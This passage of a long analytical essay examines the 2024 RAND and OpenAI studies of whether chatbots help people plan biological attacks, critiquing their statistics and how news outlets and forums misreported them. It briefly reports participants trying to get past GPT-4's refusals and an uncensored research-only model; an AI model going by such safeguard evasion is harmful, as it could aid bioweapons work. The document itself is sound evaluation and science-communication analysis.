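Several accounts kept a caveat about the future. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that the failure of today's models to close the knowledge gap "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future". He added that more research was important because AI was available to everyone and advancing too fast for governments to keep up. RAND's newsletter also said research would need to continue as the technology evolved.

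This was a useful warning, and it made clear that RAND was not promising that chatbots would stay harmless. But it rested on the assumption that the 2023 models could not help, which made the finding about them sound more settled than it was. Neither the newsletter nor DailyAI gave the number of teams, mentioned that the models had safeguards, or repeated the report's admission that its results could not rule out a risk. In October, the newsletter had plainly told readers what was still unknown about existing models, but in January it mentioned uncertainty only about later ones.

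### Whether the short wording was fair

RAND had good reasons to be blunt. Its preliminary report had led to headlines saying that chatbots could help plan attacks, and few readers of those headlines would have learned much from a correction that began "no statistically significant difference". Some would have taken "significant" to mean "important". A press release also needs a conclusion, and a research institute that publishes a frightening preliminary finding has some duty to publicise the less frightening final one just as clearly.

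The conclusion rested on the chat logs as well as a p-value. The scores rule out a "meaningful" increase, if "meaningful" means large enough to make a typical poor plan workable.

Mouton and colleagues also cited a database of terrorist attacks spanning fifty years, in which 36 of 209,706 attacks involved a biological weapon and their median death toll was zero. If biological attacks usually fail for reasons that a better plan wouldn't fix, even a gain of 0.8 points on RAND's scale, about the largest consistent with the data, might add very little to the danger.

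That last argument is reasonable, but it comes from the historical record, not the experiment. It is also less reassuring about rare attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, which were the reason for the study. The press release presented a judgement based on several kinds of evidence as though it were a single finding, and readers could not tell how much of it came from the experiment.

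RAND could have used a better title without making it longer. The report's final paragraph has a much better short version, that the researchers "did not identify any substantial advantage" from a language model, and RAND printed it in large type as a pull quote. A title such as "Study Finds No Substantial Advantage from Chatbots in Planning a Biological Attack" would have been one word shorter than the real one. It would still have left "substantial" undefined, and some readers would still have taken "finds no" to mean "there is no", but readers would have learned that the result came from one study of chatbots and was about planning.

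### The forum titles

A LessWrong post now called *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* reported the result on 25 January 2024. Its original title was "RAND doesn't believe current LLMs are helpful for bioweapons development". A moderator changed it because he didn't think it made sense to attribute such a specific belief to an organisation as big and messy as RAND.

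RAND's later publications bear him out. At the end of 2025 it published the paper by Brent and McKelvey, who state in their title that AI models "Increase Biological Weapons Risk". In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described another RAND report, with nine measures to prevent a large AI-enabled attack. Brent and McKelvey's evidence came from dialogues with three models from 2024, and they did not run a trial with an internet-only group. In design, their paper is closer to the preliminary report of October 2023 than to the experiment of January 2024. Readers who compared it with the 2024 press release might wrongly conclude that RAND had repeated its experiment and got the opposite answer. The paper's title is as unqualified as the press release's.

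The moderator's new title fixed the attribution but described the statistical result less accurately. The earlier wording, "Doesn't believe … are helpful", fairly described what Mouton and colleagues thought, since they had written that attack planning lay beyond the models' capability frontier. The new wording, "Finds no effect", describes a result that the experiment did not produce and that no experiment could. The new title also refers to the viability of attacks, but the experts scored the viability of plans.

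A commenter suggested the title "RAND experiment found current LLMs aren't helpful for bioweapons attack planning", because RAND had not stated its overall beliefs and planning might not cover every phase of developing a weapon. Of the three titles, this one most accurately describes what RAND studied, but "aren't helpful" still treats a null result as proof of no help. Although the suggested title covers only planning, the commenter thought the experiment was considerable evidence that current models gave no more than trivial help with any part of weapons development.

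A day later, Lizka (2024) posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, which she credited to the LessWrong moderator. She explained that she had probably shared earlier claims about AI and bioterrorism in a newsletter and in private conversations, and that it "seems important to boost this negative result". This is a good habit, because people who pass on alarming findings often fail to pass on the reassuring ones that follow. Another commenter, Tom McGrath, was disappointed that the study was getting less attention than papers with worse comparison groups or none.

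The phrase "negative result" is a problem because anyone who boosts a null result under that name is likely to spread a claim of no effect. Altman and Bland had warned medical researchers against the label. Lizka's post was much more careful than its title. It quoted RAND's phrase "statistically indistinguishable", explained that nobody had assessed how well the teams could carry out their plans, and highlighted the differences between teams as a limitation.

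### What the commenters objected to

In the highest-voted comment on Lizka's post, Chris Leong pointed out that the models had safeguards. He doubted that the result would apply to an openly released model, because users could probably remove its safeguards or even train it further for the purpose. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that the study had more bearing on models that a company runs on its own servers than on models anyone can download.

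A commenter, aogara, agreed that RAND should have included unfiltered models but doubted that this had changed the result much. aogara cited the black cell, whose skill at getting past refusals had, by RAND's account, contributed little to its plan. But that was one team with one model, and getting past a model's refusals is not the same as using a model that has none. Leong's objection therefore still holds as a limit on what RAND tested. Another commenter suggested repeating the experiment with an open model whose safeguards had been removed.

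Agustín Covarrubias worried instead about well-funded attackers with almost no expertise, and he thought RAND had tested only researchers. Lizka replied that the two crimson cells had no background in biology. Covarrubias retracted his comment, but Lizka told him he didn't need to, because it was unclear how much those two cells could add. He then restored it with a note that RAND had tested such teams, but without a control group. In less than three days, the two of them had described the evidence on novices more accurately than any headline had.

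RAND gave the 36 biological attacks as 0.0001 per cent of the total, and people on both forums copied the figure without noticing the arithmetic error. The correct share is about 0.017 per cent, roughly 170 times as high. That is still tiny, so the error does not affect RAND's argument.

### Later retellings

Research papers that cited the RAND report left out the dates of its findings and some of their limits. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to information through current public models does not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could "plan and conduct" a biological attack, but RAND had tested only planning. In the same passage, they said that information is one part of a longer chain, and that nobody had yet shown how better access to it changes the risk across the whole chain. That caution is hard to reconcile with a conclusion that also covers conducting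 an attack.

Peppin and colleagues also quoted the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body set up by the US Congress, which had reached a similar view in January 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) then credited the commission with finding no meaningful increase in risk "as of late 2024". Peppin and colleagues published their review around then, but the commission's statement was almost a year older. The later date makes the January judgement appear to cover all the models released during 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* supports the claim partly with a 2023 work by Mouton and colleagues, apparently the preliminary report, which contained no comparison.

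Gupta and colleagues did better in this respect. They attached RAND's p-value to the wrong number of cells, but they reported "no statistically significant difference in plan viability" and made clear that the models dated from the summer of 2023. Both details fit in one sentence, which suggests that later writers did not omit them for lack of space.

A review of uplift research posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026 contains a more basic mistake. It says that model A slightly lowered scores and model B slightly raised them, but RAND found the reverse. Although neither difference was significant, the swap matters because the review goes on to suggest that safeguards held down the uplift in RAND's study. The reversed signs seem to support this because model A refused more often, but in RAND's actual results model A was the one that slightly raised scores.

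The review also describes RAND's participants as novices in one passage and as a mixture of 36 "experts, students, and novices" in another. The 36 people in the main comparison were researchers in teams with relevant research experience. The only near-novices were in the crimson cells and were not among the 36. The review says novices with a chatbot could only produce plans with "major flaws" and calls this result non-significant. The quoted words are RAND's general definition of a score of 2, and one of the two crimson plans scored close to that. RAND could not have run a significance test on the crimson cells because they had no internet-only counterpart.

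## The OpenAI study of January 2024

OpenAI published its experiment on 31 January 2024, six days after RAND announced its final report. RAND had asked teams for whole attack plans and had only 12 scores for its main comparison. OpenAI had 100 people work alone on research tasks with known correct answers, which produced about 500 responses to grade. The known answers allowed more objective grading, but OpenAI also compared the groups in dozens of ways, and whether its result counts as significant depends on how one accounts for those comparisons.

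### Participants, tasks and grading

Fifty participants were biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were "student-level", meaning they had taken at least one university course in biology. Peppin and colleagues list them as undergraduates, but their median age was 25, and OpenAI admitted that they were more educated and experienced than it had expected. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model.

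Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that also worked on RAND's study, wrote one task for each of the five stages into which OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant did all five tasks in random order. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Walsh wrote that the experiment used "just one threat scenario", which seems inconsistent with five deliberately unrelated tasks.

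Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours. OpenAI listed the time limit as a weakness because a real attacker could take much longer. However, all but two participants finished, and the median time in each cohort was a little over three hours.

The study used five measures. Graders marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the detail needed to carry them out) and innovation (whether it found new approaches). The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty. An expert from Gryphon marked the answers using a detailed rubric for each task, a second expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI checked them again with an automated grader. The human graders did not know who had used a model, though they might have been able to guess in some cases because answers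 written with GPT-4 tended to be longer.

One grading rule probably made the study less sensitive. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for any later ones, because in practice the early failure would have stopped the work. Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who found nothing useful. Letting a single omission affect a score this heavily widens the spread of scores, which makes any average difference harder to detect.

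### Two versions of GPT-4

In the model group, experts used the research-only model, which answers dangerous biology questions instead of refusing them, and students used the ordinary GPT-4. These experts worked at a secure site without their phones, and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A second check, which also counted technical errors, found a smaller gap, with problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones.

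If the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, the reason could be their knowledge of biology, the lack of refusals, or both. The research-only model also wrote longer lists, gave more figures and cited sources more readily, some of which it had made up. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, but gave the unusual student sample as its reason. Its next test separated the two factors. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that both experts and novices were randomly assigned to the internet, the ordinary model or a research-only version.

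Participants in the model groups did not have to use GPT-4, and some never did, while others relied on it completely. OpenAI kept all of them in the analysis, reasoning that a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool. This is defensible, though it may have shrunk the measured difference.

### The scores

| Measure | Experts with the research-only model | Students with ordinary GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
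| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | No gain, low scores in all groups | No gain, low scores in all groups |
| Time taken | No reduction | No reduction |
| Self-rated difficulty | No clear trend | No clear trend |

The first two rows give the average gain over the internet-only group across the five tasks. Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts. On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

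The completeness gain is harder to interpret. OpenAI suggested that a language model writes down everything relevant it can produce, while a person searching the web may leave out a detail even after recognising its importance. In that case the model would raise the score without adding to the user's knowledge. The lack of innovation may be due more to the task than to the model, since participants who knew a standard method had no reason to invent another.

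The internet-only groups had a fairly strong starting point, too. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information people could already find online.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how to run uplift studies, converts the result into a ratio of 1.15, or 15% better performance with the model. It lists all five of OpenAI's measures beside that figure without indicating which ones the ratio reflects. It also gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. That ratio is impossible on a scale that stops at 10 if the internet-only average is above 2, so a ratio is a poor way to set the threshold for scores like these.

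### Fifty tests and a footnote

OpenAI's main tests, described in an appendix, were one-sided t-tests comparing the model and internet-only groups on every measure, for every task, in each cohort. OpenAI does not state the number of tests, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50. With 50 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which none of the differences met. OpenAI repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and again found nothing significant.

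OpenAI reported in the main text that the accuracy gains were not significant. It added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote gives no p-value and does not identify the difference. The difference is most likely the experts' gain of 0.88, because the students' gain of 0.25 would be significant only if their total scores varied very little.

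If the footnote does refer to the experts, it implies an upper limit on the standard error of their gain. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test is significant at 0.05 when the difference is at least 1.68 times its standard error. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.52 points, and the 95% confidence interval is no wider than about −0.2 to +1.9. The true gain could have been close to nothing or nearly two points out of ten.

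The footnote also changes two things at once. It drops the correction, and it replaces five separate task scores with one total. Using a total matters even without dropping the correction. A person's luck on one task partly cancels out over five, so a total can be significant when none of its parts comes close. Suppose that GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations on every task, and that a person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3. The gain on the total would then be about 0.6 standard deviations. A single test of the total would detect it about 67% of the time, compared with about 4% for a test of any one task at the corrected threshold.

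Accounts of the study treat the footnote very differently. Walsh wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", which is too broad, since the footnote covers only total accuracy. Peppin and colleagues recorded "No statistically significant uplift" and did not mention the correction. Gupta and colleagues mentioned it in their appendix, summarising the result as at most mild uplift, "not sig. after correction". In their main text, they described OpenAI's evaluations as lacking control groups and randomisation, but in the appendix they classified the study as a randomised controlled trial.

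### What 25 people per group can detect

OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". The smallest detectable effect depends on the number of tests. The figures in the table are for one-sided t-tests with 25 people in each group.

| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations |
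|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (total accuracy in one cohort) | 0.05 | 0.7 standard deviations | 54% |
| 2 (total accuracy in both cohorts) | 0.025 | 0.8 | 41% |
| 10 (accuracy by task and cohort) | 0.005 | 1.0 | 19% |
| 50 (all measures, tasks and cohorts) | 0.001 | 1.2 | 8% |

Researchers commonly call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect, so the study had a reasonable chance of finding a large effect on total accuracy but very little chance of finding a moderate one on any one task. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, GPT-4 would have had to raise them by about 2.3 points out of 10 for the corrected test to detect the gain reliably.

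Dividing the participants into two cohorts let OpenAI study two kinds of attacker, but it also left too few people to study either one well. A study needs about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with one planned test. OpenAI's 100 participants would have been just about enough if they had all been experts. Running all 50 tests with the same 80% chance for each would have required about 125 people per group, or 500 in total.

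OpenAI said it limited the study to 100 participants because of information hazards, cost and time. The information hazard is specific to this kind of research, because each new participant is another person who has practised looking up how to create a biological threat. Cost is a less convincing reason if it refers to participants' pay. Walsh reports that the experts earned $100 an hour, so five-hour sessions for all fifty would have cost $25,000. Vetting, secure premises and expert graders presumably cost much more.

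OpenAI had no earlier study to plan from, and said it would use this one to work out sample sizes for later tests. Two years later, Hong and colleagues did calculate their sample size in advance, settling on about 75 people per group for a trial with a single main comparison.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, published a critique soon after the study came out. He thought OpenAI had underreported the danger, probably by accident, by applying an unnecessary correction.

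He argues that the Bonferroni correction is meant to stop researchers from making many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one looks impressive. In his view, OpenAI needed only one test because it began with an obvious hypothesis, that access to a model makes people more accurate. By OpenAI's own account, that test would have been significant.

He is right that giving 50 tests equal weight was a bad way to answer the main question. Clinical researchers avoid this problem by naming one primary outcome in advance and treating the rest as secondary, so that testing a measure like self-rated difficulty doesn't make it harder to find an effect on accuracy. In practice, OpenAI also treated accuracy as the main result, since its opening summary mentions a mild uplift in "accuracy" and no other measure. The Bonferroni correction was also stricter than necessary, because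 accuracy and completeness were scored on the same answers and the correction doesn't adjust for that overlap.

OpenAI studied five measures and did not name any of them as primary in its report. Completeness could have been the primary measure. So could time, since the idea that a chatbot mainly saves effort is at least as common as the idea that it improves answers. If time had fallen and accuracy had stayed the same, a critic could have called time the obvious hypothesis. Accuracy looks like the only sensible choice partly because it showed the largest gain. Even someone who had chosen accuracy beforehand would have had two cohorts to test, and the footnote does not show whether the result would survive a correction for two tests.

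Marcus sometimes confuses the tasks with the measures. He describes the experts' 0.88 points as an average "across 5 different measures", but it is the average for one measure across five tasks. He also quotes an academic friend's prediction that a weighted sum of "the five dependent variables" would show a "massively significant" effect, because nine of ten comparisons went the same way. Those ten comparisons seem to cover only accuracy, on five tasks in each of two cohorts. A sum of the five measures would include innovation, time and difficulty, on which the model made no clear difference, so it could well show a weaker effect than accuracy alone.

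Marcus also cited the consistency of the experts' results. By OpenAI's count, more of the experts with GPT-4 than of those without it scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each of the five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The five tasks were not independent, as coin flips are, because the same 50 experts did all of them. If chance had put a few unusually capable biologists in the model group, they would have raised its scores on every task. If a person's scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3, a group using a useless model would have higher average accuracy on all five tasks about one time in ten. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen about one time in six. The correlation for counts of high scores would be somewhat different, but the same problem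 applies. Marcus also picked the cohort with the more consistent results after seeing both. The students provide some independent support, because they were different people and their average accuracy also rose, though by much less.

Marcus is right that 25 people per group is very few and that no study can prove the absence of an effect. This is a fair criticism of press coverage, but OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-4 had no effect. It wrote that access to the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", which is close to what Marcus believed.

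He added that a competent journal would have objected because OpenAI reported neither its p-value nor the test it had used. He was wrong about the test, since OpenAI's appendix names the t-test, the Bonferroni correction, the Mann-Whitney test and the test used for high scores. The appendix also has a table of effect sizes and p-values for an analysis of how many high scores each person achieved. The complaint about p-values is fairer, because neither the main text nor the footnote gives one for total accuracy, the result that Marcus and most other readers cared about. The footnote is consistent with a p-value of either 0.04 or 0.0004, which would justify very different levels of concern.

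OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the uncorrected result in a footnote, which Marcus relied on for his strongest argument. A company that wanted to bury an awkward result could have left it out. Still, a footnote was a strange place for it. Researchers usually adopt a strict threshold to restrain their own wish to find an effect, but a company testing its own product may prefer to find nothing, and a strict threshold makes that outcome more likely. That is a reason to put the uncorrected result in the main text beside the corrected one.

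### One expert against four

On the formulation task, 1 of the 25 experts with only the internet scored at least 8 for accuracy, compared with 4 of the 25 with the research-only model. Marcus also found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned this comparison. On one reading, he wrote, experts were four times more likely to succeed with a language model.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on only five experts out of 50 who reached the threshold. If the model made no difference and those five had fallen into the two groups at random, at least four of them would have landed in the model group about 17% of the time (the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which is usually a little more sensitive, and did not find significance either. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about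 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with the model halving the number of high scorers or multiplying it by thirty. One more successful expert in the internet-only group would have cut the ratio from four to two.

"Succeed" is also too strong a word for reaching a score of 8. OpenAI chose 8 as a level for increased concern and explained that, in principle, only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the step. Thresholds of 7 and 8 gave similar results, while 9 and 10 left little to analyse because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. Marcus himself objected that the threshold was arbitrary and that dividing scores into "high" and "low" discards information, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the resulting ratio.

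The fourfold ratio is still important. If the true rates were 4% and 16%, the model would produce three extra high scorers for every 25 experts. A study would need about 75 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The comparison is a good reason to run a larger study of experts, as Marcus later recommended, with a single test registered in advance and no Bonferroni correction.

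### False alarms and missed effects

OpenAI itself had doubts about its statistics. It described the evaluation as a "tripwire", a test that signals the need for caution and further work. It argued that many modern statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but that in tests of model risk false negatives "are potentially much more costly", because nobody can rely on a tripwire that fails to go off. The same worry led Marcus to reject the correction, and it is in tension with OpenAI's decision to use one.

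Suppose that, in a single comparison, the model is equally likely to have no effect or an effect of half a standard deviation. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of missing a real effect from 46% to 92%. The stricter threshold is worth having only if a false alarm is more than about nine times as bad as a miss. For a tripwire, a miss is surely worse, since it could lead a company to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while a false alarm leads to more testing.

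OpenAI still should not have run 50 uncorrected tests. If the model had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant 92% of the time. A tripwire that goes off that often without cause is useless, because people would soon learn to ignore it. The better solution is to run fewer tests. One planned test of total accuracy in each cohort would have needed only a mild correction, and the other measures could still have helped to explain the result.

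Vaccaro and colleagues later turned OpenAI's argument into recommendations. Like OpenAI, they consider a missed risk worse than a false alarm, and they warn that the Bonferroni correction "can hide real risks". They want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and to design studies with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. With 25 people in each group and a single one-sided test, OpenAI's study had that chance only for effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

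An equivalence test is recommended when a difference is not significant. OpenAI could not have run one because it had set no threshold for a dangerous increase in accuracy. It called for research on where to set that threshold.

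## How the OpenAI result was reported, and whether it contradicts RAND's

OpenAI summarized its study by writing that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". Within about a day, some journalists took this to mean that GPT-4 makes bioweapons slightly easier to create, and others that it poses little risk. A LessWrong post reported that OpenAI had found no effect. OpenAI's wording allows all of these readings, and it is also more definite than the data support.

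### "At most a mild uplift"

"At most" implies an upper limit on the effect, which the study was too small to establish. If OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 1.0 standard deviations, regardless of how much their scores varied. The data therefore did not rule out a large effect.

"Mild" is a judgement about size, but OpenAI wrote further down the same page that it was "uncertain about the meaningfulness of the increases we observed". In an appendix, it counted how many of each expert's five answers scored at least 7 or 8 for accuracy, and called the effect of GPT-4 on that count "moderately large". That effect was not significant either, and a count of high scores is a different measure from an average. But almost every reader saw only "mild", although both terms describe the same people's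 answers.

OpenAI called the effect "uplift" even though it had failed its significance test. In the next sentence, OpenAI wrote that "this uplift is not large enough to be conclusive", which presents the effect as real and only its size as the problem. The result was inconclusive because the study had too few participants, and the same 0.88 points would have been conclusive in a larger study. A reader could easily come away thinking that the effect was real but too small to matter.

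The phrase has a good defence. "At most" may have been meant to limit the claim rather than the effect, so that the sentence means "the most we can claim is a mild uplift, and perhaps not even that". On this reading, "mild" describes the estimate, and readers learn the direction and rough size of the result, which they would not learn from "no significant difference". OpenAI also admitted straight away that the result was inconclusive. When a test is meant to work as a tripwire, mentioning a possible effect is better than reporting only a null result.

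OpenAI could also have meant that the experts' gain was a high estimate because the version of GPT-4 they used never refused requests. It did warn that users of the public version would not necessarily see the same uplift. However, the lack of web browsing and data analysis tools may have reduced the gain. OpenAI thought that adding them could make GPT-4 non-trivially more useful.

The first defence is probably close to what OpenAI meant, but it isn't how most people use "at most". OpenAI worded the result better in its discussion, where it wrote that the research-only model "may increase" experts' ability to find information about biological threats. That sentence specifies who might benefit and what they might get better at, and "may" conveys the uncertainty. Quartz quoted it, but the other outlets mostly used the opening line.

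### How a test score became the chance of an attack

Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* began by reporting that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. Bloomberg took "at most" from OpenAI and added "a slight risk" itself. The same combination appears in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* and in Semafor's report by Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. But OpenAI had measured only uplift in accuracy, which is the difference between two groups' scores, and not risk, which is the probability of something bad happening.

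OpenAI's own wording contributed to the confusion. "Biological threat creation accuracy" sounds like a measure of how well people create threats, but the participants only answered research questions. Later in its article, Bloomberg quoted a version of the sentence that refers to an uplift in "information acquisition for biological threat creation". This describes the experiment better, but Bloomberg's headline and first sentence were still about risk.

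Other outlets described the risk as a probability. The Verge's headline was *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, and Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) referred to a "slight chance". These phrases suggest that ChatGPT will most likely give no help. But OpenAI estimated how much the average participant gained, which could reflect a little help for everyone or a lot of help for a few people.

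Gizmodo went furthest, reporting the 0.88-point increase as an "8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". The increase was 8.8% of the maximum score, but it was a larger percentage of the internet-only group's average, which was below 10. Gizmodo also joked about "a few percentage points" when the outcome is the end of humanity, as if the study had measured the added probability of a catastrophe. But it did report that the result was not statistically significant and that OpenAI had not tested anyone's ability to build a weapon. Semafor repeated the joke without either caveat, in a passage suggesting that OpenAI might be playing down the danger.

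Nobody can convert these scores into the probability of a successful attack without knowing much more about attacks. Suppose an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and someone has an independent 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 60%, the total more than doubles, to about 8%. If there is also a sixth step, in the laboratory, where the person has a one-in-a-thousand chance with or without the chatbot, the total rises from about 0.003% to 0.008%. The ratio is the same, but the increase is a thousand times smaller.

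OpenAI thought the second case was closer to the truth. It wrote that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information, since bioterrorism is rare even though dangerous information is easy to find. Semafor reported the point about easily found information. Like RAND's argument from past attacks, OpenAI's argument supports "little risk", but it would apply equally if GPT-4 had raised scores by three points.

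Several reports also got details of the study wrong. Bloomberg and Gizmodo wrote that participants in the model group used the unrestricted version of GPT-4, but the students used the ordinary version. This error makes the students' gain of 0.25 points look like the most that an unrestricted model could do for people with little training. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that GPT-4 made no significant difference "except for a slight increase in accuracy for the student-level group". The experts' gain was three and a half times as large, and neither gain was significant. VentureBeat also wrote that OpenAI had concluded that current models do not pose a "substantial risk", but that claim does not appear in OpenAI's text.

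### "No more risky than online search"

Omitting the significance test can make a result look more certain than it is, but a report that includes the test can still mislead readers. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, was more complete than most of the news stories. It gave all four average gains, stated that none was significant and correctly described which model each group used. Its subtitle nevertheless called GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", and the item concluded that the model provided no more information than a user could find on the web.

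The newsletter also contradicted itself. Its summary describes GPT-4 as "barely more helpful than the web", which at least matches the direction of the estimates, while "no more risky" treats a null result as proof of no difference. The newsletter then called the result "a welcome antidote" to the fears spread by "AI alarmists", but an inconclusive study gives little reason to dismiss those fears. The newsletter could fairly have said that the people predicting disaster had not yet produced good evidence that chatbots help attackers.

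The LessWrong post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* quoted OpenAI's phrase "mild uplifts" directly below its title. The title closely follows that of the forum's RAND post from the week before, and it doesn't suit OpenAI's study. RAND measured viability, but OpenAI had not asked anyone to plan an attack. "Current LLMs" is also broad for a study of GPT-4 alone. The word "also" implies that a second null result had confirmed the first.

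Anyone who saw only DailyAI's two headlines would have thought that the evidence had changed direction within days. In January it reported that language models "don't increase risk", and a week later its headline was *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe*. The word "maybe" makes this one of the more accurate headlines, and the article added that it was "not time to panic, yet". The Decoder, another AI news site, avoided suggesting a reversal by introducing the study as work on an early warning system, and it quoted OpenAI's phrase without presenting it as a risk.

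The Verge was unusual in mentioning OpenAI's footnote on total accuracy. In passages that the blogger Ben Werdmuller quoted, it reported that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a statistically significant advantage. The footnote's statement was conditional on assessing only total accuracy, but The Verge reported it as a finding.

However, The Verge may have been right that the footnote covers everyone. The average gain across both cohorts is about 0.57 points. With 50 people on each side, this would pass a single one-sided test if the standard deviation of people's average scores was 1.7 points or less, which is quite plausible. On either reading of the footnote, The Verge reported a significant advantage under a headline about a small chance.

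### Whether the studies disagree

OpenAI believed its conclusions differed from RAND's, and suggested that the research-only model, larger sample, scoring and task design might explain why. It said RAND had concluded that language models do not increase access to information, although RAND scored whole attack plans. Marcus, who thought OpenAI was mistaken to correct for multiple tests, also wrote that OpenAI's result had to be reconciled with RAND's. VentureBeat called the two studies consistent.

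| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 12 teams of three | 100 individuals, in two cohorts of 50 |
| Expertise | Mixed teams with relevant research experience | Biology PhDs in one cohort, people with at least one university biology course in the other |
| Task | One complete attack plan | Five unrelated research tasks |
| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | One session of up to five hours |
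| Models | Two unnamed chatbots with safeguards | GPT-4, without refusals for experts and with safeguards for students |
| Scoring | Eight experts judged feasibility from 1 to 9 | An expert marked answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and a second expert checked them |
| Average difference with a model | −0.22 points for viability | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) for accuracy |
| Significant? | No (p = 0.64) | No, after correction for multiple tests |

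Any of these differences could matter. Safeguards are an obvious candidate. The students faced refusals, as RAND's teams did, and their result was closer to RAND's than the experts' result was. But the students also knew less biology than the experts, so refusals may not be the reason.

The time participants spent may also matter. A RAND team could put up to 240 hours into a single plan, while OpenAI's participants typically spent about three hours on all five tasks. A chatbot's ready-made answer might improve on what one person can find in half an hour but not on what three people can find in seven weeks. However, hardly anyone in OpenAI's study ran out of time, and participants with GPT-4 did not finish sooner than those without it.

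OpenAI's scoring probably favoured chatbots more than RAND's did. Its rubrics gave credit for including the right steps and details, and people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers. RAND's experts judged whether a whole plan would work, so a mistake in one part could undermine the rest. In Mouton and colleagues' third scenario, for example, the team with model A scored only 1.25 for biology because its details were sparse and partly wrong. The team then based its operational planning on those mistakes. The report does not establish whether the errors came from the chatbot.

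The numbers don't show that the two results disagree, though any of these explanations would be possible if they did. Standard deviations allow a rough comparison between the two scales. RAND's estimate is a loss of about 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +0.9. OpenAI gave no standard deviation for total accuracy, but its footnote implies a minimum effect. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test is significant only if the gain is at least 0.47 standard deviations. If the footnote covers both cohorts together, the minimum is 0.33. RAND's interval includes both figures.

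Testing the difference between the studies gives the same answer. If the experts gained 0.47 standard deviations, their result is about 0.72 standard deviations above RAND's. Even if chatbots had the same true effect in both experiments, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five.

The footnote sets no maximum, so the experts' gain may have been larger than 0.47 standard deviations. It would have had to be at least about 0.9 to differ significantly from RAND's estimate, which would require the experts' average scores to have a standard deviation of less than one point. That seems unlikely on a ten-point scale where one early omission could lose someone the credit for every later step.

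The comparison is loose because the standard deviations measure different kinds of variation. RAND's measures the spread among single plans by different teams, in four scenarios of unequal difficulty, while OpenAI's measures the spread among individuals' averages over the same five tasks. Averaging reduces the spread due to luck, so the same gain in points amounts to more standard deviations than on a single task.

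Comparing the results in points is no better, because RAND's points rate the feasibility of a plan and OpenAI's come from a checklist. Still, "at most a mild uplift" would have suited RAND's data better than OpenAI's, since RAND's whole interval, which ends at +0.8, lies below the experts' gain of 0.88 that OpenAI called mild.

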